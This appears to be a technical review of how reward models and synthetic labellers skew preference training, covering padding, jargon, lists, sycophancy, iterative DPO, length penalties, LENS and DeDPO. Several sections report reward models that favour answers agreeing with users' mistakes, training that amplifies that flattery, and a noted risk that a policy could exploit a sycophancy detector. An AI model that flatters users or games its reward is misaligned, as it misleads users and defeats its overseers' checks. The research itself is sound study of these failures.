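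The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people picked it in 33.7%. The reward models picked the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%, so a model can overrate jargon even if it picks it less than half the time. The reward models chose lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The reward models picked the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. The language-model judges picked the flattering answer 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Averaged over the five features, the reward models' miscalibration was 39.4%.

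Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random, with no ties, would average 0.75. The length pairs scored 0.72 and the sycophancy pairs 0.74, so the majority vote on any single pair is little evidence of a real preference. The overall preference against padding is better supported, because the 33.7% corresponds to 30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, and random votes would rarely produce a share that far from half.

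### How much the training data explain

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference dataset. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, it won 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, each feature's correlation with the winning label was about the same as in the test pairs, where people did not generally favour these features.

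The training data therefore explain the reward models' preference for lists, which people share, but not their preference for padding. The data partly explain the preference for jargon, where the reward models' 47.5% is closer to the training pairs' 54.4% than to the 20.9% of the people in the test. Jargon may often come with expertise in ordinary answers, and the counterfactual pairs remove that link. All of this evidence is correlational, so a stronger test would train a new reward model on data without the imbalance and check whether the bias disappeared.

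### Repairing the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner as the winner. No person or classifier has to label these synthetic preferences, but the method assumes that adding the feature never turns a losing answer into the better one. They needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

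| Feature | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training against those features could only move the models away from human preferences.

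The length result is less encouraging than the drop in skew suggests. Assuming no pair switched towards the longer answer, about 9 of every 15 switches to the shorter one made the model agree with people, and the other 6 made it disagree. The reward models seem to have learned to score long answers lower in general, without getting much better at predicting when people dislike the extra length.

### How a small bias grows

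Suppose people pick the longer of two equally good answers half the time, while a classifier picks it 60% of the time, about the skew that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. Suppose also that the classifier always gives its pick a probability of only 0.55. Soft labels keep these probabilities, so the longer answer's average is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51. Hard labels record only the picks, so the longer answer wins 60 times in 100. A student model that can tell the answers apart only by length would learn a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.04 from the soft labels and 0.41 from the hard ones, about ten times as much.

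Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the policy that training would reach at its optimum. In DPO's notation, the formula multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. One round of training therefore multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(gap/β), which is 1.08 for the soft labels and 2.25 for the hard ones when β = 0.5. The table shows the share of long answers when each round starts from the previous round's model.

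| Rounds | Soft labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 84% |
| 3 | 56% | 92% |
| 4 | 58% | 96% |

The classifier is equally biased in every round, but the effect compounds because each round starts from the latest model. If every round started from the original model, hard labels would give 69% each time. With β = 0.1, a common choice for DPO, the optimum after a single round of hard labels would be 98%, although real training usually stops well short of it. Real answers also have no fixed maximum length, so once most of them are long, the same bias favours the longest.

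Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between continuing and restarting in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained a language model to show a trait such as superstitious optimism, then repeated DPO with the latest model's answers as winners and the original model's as losers. The trait reliably grew when each round continued training the previous round's model, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. No classifier chose the winners, so the experiment tests the effect of repetition, not of a biased labeller.

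### Longer answers with every round

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) showed that much of reinforcement learning's apparent benefit could come from length. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from learned reward models.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, observed the growth in length over repeated rounds of DPO. They began with a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and trained it on existing pairs in the first round. In each later round, the latest model wrote two answers to every prompt, a reward model scored them, and the higher score became a hard label. To limit length, they added a term to the DPO loss:

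loss = −log σ(βΔ + α(|w| − |l|))

Here |w| and |l| are the lengths of the winner and loser in tokens (words or pieces of words), and α is 0.02. At the start of a round, Δ is 0. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the added term is 2, and the loss pushes the model towards the winner with 0.12 of the maximum force instead of the usual 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the push is 0.88 of the maximum. The penalty never changes which answer wins, but with a 100-token difference, a shorter winner counts about seven times as much as a longer one.

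The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The lengths are presumably in characters.

| Model | Average length | Win rate (%) | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| One round | 2,058 | 30.5 | 29.4 |
| Three rounds, no penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 |
| Three rounds, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 |

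Without the penalty, the trained model's answers became four times as long as the starting model's, and Liu and colleagues found meaningless repetition in them. This model still had the highest ordinary win rate, so a developer who looked only at that number would have chosen it. The judge probably favored the same kinds of answers as the reward model, because the reward model was trained on rankings by GPT-4. Liu and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation.

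Results on another test, Arena-Hard, give less reason to repeat the training. A single round of DPO scored 22.1%, compared with 18.1% after three rounds without the length penalty and 20.7% after three rounds with it. The choice of target length was also somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues applied no penalty in the first round because the top models on AlpacaEval wrote answers with a length of around 2,000, so they based the target on the leaderboard rather than on a measurement of what readers want.

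Length penalties don't always work this well. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of DPO with PairRM as the labeller. Average length rose from 1,409 characters to 1,709, and two kinds of length penalty lowered the final figure only to 1,689 and 1,613. When the model labelled its own answers instead, length reached 2,412. Kim and colleagues had more success when they estimated from the original preference data how often people's choices depended on qualities such as clarity or conciseness, then used instructions to the model to keep those proportions constant. Answers averaged 1,187 characters after four rounds and had a higher length-adjusted win rate than those from ordinary repeated DPO (15.2% against 13.1%).

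### Flattery

Shapira and colleagues studied how sycophancy passes from a reward model to the answers it selects. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score.

They then had a reward model pick the best of N ordinary responses. Increasing N made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A reward model can therefore favour corrections on most questions and still increase flattery on about a third overall.

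Their theory also describes when human comparisons produce such a reward model. If the Bradley-Terry form holds, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds with which people prefer agreement. For example, suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, and 1% of the time in a tenth pair where the mistake is dangerous. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model would favour corrections on average. A few pairs with a very clear winner can offset a mild general bias, provided the labels record how clear the preference was.

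Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. They haven't tested the penalty in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Separating bias from real preference

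Some of the preference for long answers is genuine. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and sometimes ask for a long answer. Removing every link between length and reward would therefore create a new error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that two common corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Some recent reward models may already overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that, on school mathematics questions, an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while newer ones could penalise them.

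If people judge both ordinary and counterfactual pairs, their choices can be used to tell whether a reward model overrates a feature or reproduces a human preference. In ordinary pairs, a long answer may win because of what it contains. In the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made, the longer version was supposed to add nothing but length, and people chose it only a third of the time. A reward model that picks it 60% of the time is overrating length. People favoured lists in both kinds of pair, so a reward model that also favours them is mostly reproducing a human preference. A model should therefore pick answers with a given feature about as often as people do, which may be far from 50% of the time.

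Padding adds no information, so it can't show how much useful detail people want. Measuring that would require pairs in which one answer adds true, relevant facts. *One Bias After Another* sets a similar standard for its mathematics questions, where reward may vary with length, but not between equally correct answers.

### How closely automatic judges match human votes

Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, compared automatic judges with 6,858 human votes, cast in July 2026, on websites that AI models had built. Users of Arena, a public site for comparing models, requested a website, tried two anonymous versions for one to ten minutes, and voted for one. The researchers removed ties, which makes the votes easier to predict, and websites that failed to build, which makes the votes harder to predict.

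The language model Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes when given only the code, and with 69.1% when also given a recording of an AI agent clicking and typing through each website. Another language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, did not improve significantly with the recordings. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on 20,160 earlier votes did slightly better than either, at 70–71%.

If people disagree about websites as often as they do about summaries and chatbot answers, 70% may be close to the limit. Having a second person vote on the same pairs would settle this.

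Agreement with votes is also a poor guide to which biases a judge will pass on. Chi and colleagues trained a website generator by reinforcement learning, once with a reward model given only code and once with one given only recordings of the websites. Both reward models agreed with people roughly 68–70% of the time. But the generator trained with the recording-based model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other. A reward model that isn't given the code can't reward its length directly, but it could still overrate something visible, such as animation. Testing for that would require pairs of websites that differ only in how much they move.

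## LENS and DeDPO: when more synthetic pairs help

Labeling more pairs with a biased classifier doesn't remove the bias. LENS (2025) avoids this problem by not using a classifier. It makes small changes to responses that people have already compared and reuses their judgments. DeDPO (2026) keeps the synthetic labels but also has people label some of the pairs. It uses the human labels to estimate the error in the synthetic ones, then subtracts that error from the training loss.

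### LENS: reusing human labels on nearby pairs

A language model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts have similar embeddings. LENS creates new pairs from these numbers without writing any new text:

1. A language model converts both responses in each human-labelled pair into embeddings of 4,096 numbers.
2. A small variational autoencoder learns to represent each embedding with 16 latent variables. An extra loss term pushes the latent values of winners and losers apart.
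3. The program adds random noise to the latent values of both responses. It makes several noisy versions and keeps the most probable ones.
4. The decoder turns these back into embeddings, and each new pair inherits the human label of the original.
5. A small reward model trains on the original and new embeddings together.

The inherited label stays correct if the noise is small compared with the difference between the two responses' true scores. Suppose the noise can change either score by at most 0.5. The gap between winner and loser then shrinks by at most 1, so a pair with a gap of 2 keeps its order, while a pair with a gap of 0.4 may not. LENS checked this with a reward model trained on 100,000 human comparisons, which ranked 93.9% of the new pairs in the same order as the originals.

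LENS generates embeddings rather than readable text, so people can't check the new pairs or use them to train a text generator with DPO. The pairs can still train a reward model that takes embeddings as input. LENS also copies the labellers' mistakes, so expanding the dataset eightfold turns one wrong label into eight wrong labels on nearly identical pairs.

### Results and cost

LENS started with 1,000 human-labelled pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF and 1,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. Each trained reward model picked the best of several responses, and a Skywork reward model scored the chosen responses. The table gives the average score before and after expanding the training data eightfold.

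| Source of new pairs | Chatbot, before | Chatbot, after | Summaries, before | Summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 1.43 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.48 |
| New text, same small reward model | 1.43 | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| New text, full language model | 1.49 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Noise added directly to embeddings | 1.43 | 1.46 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

In the text-based methods, a language model wrote new responses, and a reward model trained on more than 100,000 comparisons picked the best and worst, much as in West-of-N. LENS outperformed these strong competitors without using that extra human data. The autoencoder seems to be essential, because adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped.

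LENS also needs much less compute. Making the new chatbot pairs took 0.2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.6 hours for writing and ranking text, and the whole run took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2. The model that makes the pairs has half a million parameters, while the language model that wrote the text has 8 billion.

Reward models produced both the main scores and the labels in the text-based methods. In a separate test, the LENS paper used each kind of reward model to choose training answers for a language model, then had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' outputs. GPT-4 picked the output of the model trained with LENS 61% of the time. No people judged the outputs, so a bias shared by Skywork and GPT-4 could have inflated the gains.

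### Sampling error shrinks, but synthetic bias stays

The new pairs contain no new human judgements, so there must be a limit to how much they can help. The LENS team derive an upper bound on the reward model's error:

error ≤ C · √(D/(kN)) + ((k − 1)/k) · B · N^(−p)

N is the number of human-labelled pairs, and k is the size of the expanded dataset as a multiple of N, so k = 4 means three synthetic pairs for each original. C and B are constants, and D depends mainly on the length of the embeddings. The exponent p describes how quickly the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls with more training data.

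The term with C is the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of examples and shrinks as k grows. The term with B is the synthesis bias, which comes from differences between synthetic and real embeddings. It rises towards B · N^(−p) as k grows, because synthetic pairs make up more of the training set.

Dividing this bound by the bound for the human pairs alone gives

ratio = √(1/k) + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p)

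where ρ = B/(C√D) compares the two kinds of error. A ratio below 1 means that the synthetic pairs improve the bound. Take N = 100, k = 4 and ρ = 2:

- With p = 1, the ratio is 0.5 + 0.75 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.65. The bound falls by 35%, and with unlimited copies it would fall by 80%.
- With p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.5 + 0.75 × 2 × 1 = 2.0. The bound doubles, and more copies can't bring it back down to where it started. More human pairs wouldn't help either, because N drops out of the formula.

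These are ratios between worst-case limits, so a ratio of 2.0 doesn't mean that the actual error doubles.

LENS measures p at about 0.26 and ρ at about 0.37. From these values it concludes that enough synthetic pairs will help whenever there are more than about 66 human pairs, but its formula implies the opposite. When p is below 0.5, N^(1/2 − p) grows with N, so the bound can improve only with fewer than about 66 human pairs. With 50, it improves only after the dataset has grown more than 200-fold. With 1,000 pairs and k = 4, as in some of the paper's experiments, the ratio is 1.94. The measured gains don't contradict the bound, since a worst-case bound can be far above the actual error, but the theory doesn't explain them.

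The bound also leaves out the noise that LENS deliberately adds. That noise doesn't shrink as N grows, so some of the bias would remain even with a perfect autoencoder. In the experiments, expanding the chatbot data fourfold gave a score of 1.96 with a noise variance of 0.01, but only 1.63 with a tenth as much noise and 1.51 with a hundred times as much.

### DeDPO: estimating the labeller's error

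DeDPO trains diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The probability that such a model generates a particular image is hard to calculate, so the diffusion version of DPO adds noise to both images in a pair and uses how well the model predicts that noise in place of the log-probability.

DeDPO used human labels for 1,250 pairs of images and synthetic labels for 3,750 more. Suppose each pair contains a photorealistic image and one that follows the requested painting style more closely. People choose the photorealistic image 60% of the time, while the synthetic labeller chooses it 30% of the time. The share of combined labels favouring the photorealistic image is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30% = 37.5%. With 98,750 synthetic labels, that share falls to 30.4%, and the human labels have little effect on it.

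The correction requires synthetic labels on the human-labelled pairs too. On those 1,250 pairs, the developer can see that the labeller's figure is 30 points too low, and can add 30 points to its figure for all the pairs. This gives 60%, however many synthetic labels there are. DeDPO does the same with the training loss:

corrected loss = average of ℓ(synthetic) over all pairs + average of [ℓ(human) − ℓ(synthetic)] over human-labelled pairs

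Here ℓ(synthetic) is the DPO loss for a pair when the synthetic label decides the winner, and ℓ(human) is the loss when the human label does. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, the average of ℓ(synthetic) has the same expected value over both sets. The two ℓ(synthetic) terms then cancel in expectation, leaving the expected loss if people had labelled every pair. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased even if the synthetic labels are very inaccurate.

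Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced this loss in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* and used it to train image classifiers and object detectors. They show that ordinary mixing uses the same formula but multiplies the correction by the share of the data that humans labeled. With 1,250 human labels out of 5,000, ordinary mixing removes only a quarter of the bias. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) also describes the second term as a correction for the bias that the teacher model introduces.

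For a single pair, the correction can look strange. DeDPO's loss is equivalent to training on the label

w = g + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) · (z − g)

for human-labelled pairs, and on g alone for the others, where g is the synthetic probability that A wins and z is the human choice (1 for A, 0 for B). Suppose g is 0.9 and one pair in four has a human label. If the person picks A, w is 1.3, and if the person picks B, it is −2.7. Neither is a possible probability, but the average is right. If people pick A 70% of the time on pairs like this, w averages 0.1 on the human-labelled pairs and 0.9 on the rest, which comes to 0.7 overall.

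Such extreme labels make training less stable. Zhu and colleagues found that minimising the corrected loss directly could be unstable, so they introduced the correction gradually. The problem gets worse with more synthetic pairs, because the multiplier in the formula rises from 4 with 3,750 pairs to 80 with 98,750.

### Which pairs people have to label

The proof requires people to label a random sample of pairs. If they label mostly portraits, DeDPO will correct the labels on landscapes using the labeller's mistakes on portraits. Sending people only the pairs on which the labeller is unsure creates the same problem, because its mistakes on those pairs probably differ from its mistakes elsewhere.

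Weighting can fix this if the developer knows how the two sets differ. For example, if portraits make up half of the human-labelled pairs but a quarter of the rest, each labelled portrait should count half as much. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased if either these weights or the synthetic labels are accurate, which is why they call it doubly robust. But weighting cannot help with a kind of image that people never labelled.

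The synthetic labeller must also not have been trained on the human labels used for the correction. If it has memorised them, z − g is close to zero on those pairs, and the developer sees no error to correct even if the labeller is often wrong on other pairs. DeDPO therefore recommends a general-purpose model that has already finished training. Another option is to train the labeller on half of the human labels and use the other half for the correction, but DeDPO reports that this noticeably harms both models when labels are scarce.

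Even an unbiased loss can give a poor result, because the synthetic labeller's error is estimated from a limited number of human labels. Suppose a developer with unlimited synthetic labels wants to estimate how often people prefer photorealistic images, and the true figure is about 50%. If the labeller is right 80% of the time and errs equally in both directions, the corrected estimate from 1,250 human labels is about as precise as an estimate from 1,560 human labels alone. At 95% accuracy, it is as precise as one from 6,250. At 50%, it is only as precise as one from 625, so the developer would do better to discard the synthetic labels.

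Training an image generator is more complicated than estimating one percentage, but the general analysis by Zhu and colleagues has the same limit. Unless the synthetic labels are perfect, the error depends on the number of human labels. The DeDPO theorem gives a more favorable result, with a sampling error that shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, but it assumes a rate of learning that doesn't account for the growing multiplier.

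Correcting the bias in synthetic labels adds variance, so when the labels are good enough, it can be better to leave the bias in. Zhu and colleagues trained detectors to find objects in laser scans from the nuScenes driving dataset. With a sixteenth of the human labels, the corrected loss had an accuracy score of 12.30, compared with 11.60 for ordinary mixing and 11.15 for human labels alone. With a quarter of the labels, ordinary mixing did best, scoring 28.36, compared with 27.48 for the corrected loss.

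### Three sources of synthetic labels

The DeDPO team trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. Their main dataset was FiFA-5K, which contains 5,000 human-labelled pairs from a filtered collection. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and replaced the other 3,750 with labels from one of three sources:

- a model trained on the human-labelled pairs (self-training);
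- CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text;
- Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model that reads text and images.

Qwen agreed with people on just over 80% of held-out pairs, and CLIP on about 50%, no better than guessing. The table shows the generated images' average score from PickScore, a reward model for images. Higher scores are better.

| Labels | SD 1.5, ordinary DPO | SD 1.5, DeDPO | SDXL, ordinary DPO | SDXL, DeDPO |
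|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | – | 22.57 | – |
| 1,250 human + self-training | 21.79 | 21.84 | 22.60 | 22.62 |
| 1,250 human + CLIP | 21.46 | 21.90 | 22.50 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human + Qwen | 21.71 | 21.91 | 22.61 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | – | 22.84 | – |

With Qwen's labels, DeDPO matched ordinary DPO trained on four times as many human labels. The SDXL results fit the theory well. CLIP's labels added nothing to the human labels, while Qwen's more accurate labels added a lot. Self-training, which breaks the independence assumption, gained little from the correction.

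The results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are harder to explain. DeDPO did almost as well with CLIP's labels as with Qwen's, and with either set it beat training on the 1,250 human labels alone. CLIP's labels are right only half the time, so they should contain almost no information about which image people prefer, and part of DeDPO's gain must come from something else. The loss may, for example, weight the human labels more usefully during training.

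On a second dataset, HPDv2, extra labels made less difference. Ordinary DPO on SDXL scored 22.48 with 1,250 human labels and 22.53 with 5,000, while DeDPO with Qwen's labels scored 22.55. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary DPO with Qwen's labels slightly outscored DeDPO, 21.69 to 21.66.

The DeDPO paper also examines the prompts on which Qwen and people disagreed. Qwen favoured images that followed the requested artistic style, but often failed to connect words such as "8k" with realistic detail. People favoured photorealistic images, even when these ignored parts of the prompt. DeDPO treats the human labels as correct, so it would push a generator towards photorealism on such prompts, even where Qwen's choice followed the prompt more closely.

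To compare systematic and random errors, the team replaced Qwen's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of those at random, which roughly matched the accuracy of Qwen's labels. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored worse with the random errors, at 21.49 with ordinary DPO and 21.72 with DeDPO. Random errors can therefore do more harm than systematic ones. Qwen's mistakes may fall mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does little damage, while random flips also affect pairs with a clear winner.

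### Adding more synthetic labels

In the main scaling test, the team kept about 1,200 human-labelled pairs and added increasing numbers of Qwen-labelled pairs. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each mixture and also scored the images with HPSv2, another image reward model.

| Synthetic pairs | PickScore, ordinary DPO | PickScore, DeDPO | HPSv2, ordinary DPO | HPSv2, DeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
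| 3,800 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 27.39 | 27.80 |
| 8,800 | 21.82 | 21.92 | 27.61 | 27.76 |
| 38,800 | 21.70 | 21.96 | 27.37 | 27.76 |
| 98,800 | 21.69 | 21.89 | 27.29 | 27.70 |

Ordinary DPO improved at first and then got worse. With 98,800 synthetic pairs, it did worse on both measures than with the human labels alone (21.76 and 27.76). Bias in the synthetic labels would produce this pattern, since the human share of the labels fell from about a quarter to about 1%.

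DeDPO stayed ahead throughout, but it hardly benefited from the extra labels either. It already had nearly all of its advantage with 3,800 synthetic pairs, and both scores were slightly lower with 26 times as many. This fits the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, in which the number of human labels sets the limit. The extra pairs also can't all have come from the 5,000 in FiFA-5K, so the human-labelled pairs may no longer have been a random sample of the whole set.

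More human labels didn't help in another test, though, which increased both kinds of label together and kept the human share at 25%. DeDPO's PickScore was 21.91 with 5,000 pairs in total and 21.87 with 100,000. The DeDPO paper suggests that larger sets contain more unreliable human preferences. Training length may also matter, because the main setup for this generator used 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is about 26 passes through 5,000 pairs but little more than one through 100,000.

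### PickScore and HPSv2 are preference classifiers too

The scores in these tables come from networks trained on human comparisons, so they can have the same kinds of bias as a synthetic labeller. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built PickScore for *Pick-a-Pic*, a website where people typed a prompt, saw two images and chose one or declared a tie. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP on 583,747 of these choices with a Bradley-Terry loss, giving each image a target probability of 0.5 when there was a tie.

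On 500 held-out choices, PickScore scored 70.5%, human experts 68.0%, and random guesses 56.8%. Random guesses scored above 50% because the scoring gave half a point when only the prediction or only the label was a tie. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they didn't know what the original user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes chose a more attractive image over one that followed the prompt better.

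Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built HPSv2 similarly in *Human Preference Score v2*. They fine-tuned CLIP on 645,090 comparisons from paid annotators, who ranked images in groups of four. Agreement between annotators depended heavily on which generators they were comparing. It was 93.1% when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but 65.2% when they compared it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. DeDPO and ordinary DPO start from the same generator, so people would probably disagree often about their images as well.

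The evaluators' training data also overlaps with DeDPO's. FiFA-5K draws on Pick-a-Pic v2, an enlarged version of the dataset used to train PickScore, and HPDv2 was used to train HPSv2. A generator that learns the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users will get a higher PickScore, whether or not other people share those tastes. Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2 are still standard, and *FestDPO* (2026), a newer method for training image generators, uses prompts from both in its tests.

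The scores are still useful. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred images selected by PickScore to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time, and that PickScore ranked nine different generators much as people did. But DeDPO's gains are small on this scale. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its 0.20 advantage over ordinary DPO in the smallest scaling test means people should prefer its images only about 55% of the time.

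For a more direct comparison, the DeDPO paper adapts an earlier human evaluation but uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, another general-purpose model, as the judge. Gemini compared SDXL images for 200 prompts, choosing which was better overall and which was more attractive. On both questions, it preferred DeDPO's images to those from ordinary DPO with the same labels in about 76–78% of cases. The difference in their PickScores corresponds to a preference rate of only about 55%. Gemini also preferred DeDPO to ordinary DPO trained on all 5,000 human labels, by about 57% to 27–31% with the rest ties, although the two had nearly identical PickScores (22.83 and 22.84).

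DeDPO therefore beats ordinary mixing under every evaluator, but the margin varies widely. Human comparisons could settle this at modest cost. If people prefer DeDPO 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would have a good chance of detecting it. If Gemini's estimate is right, a few dozen would be enough.
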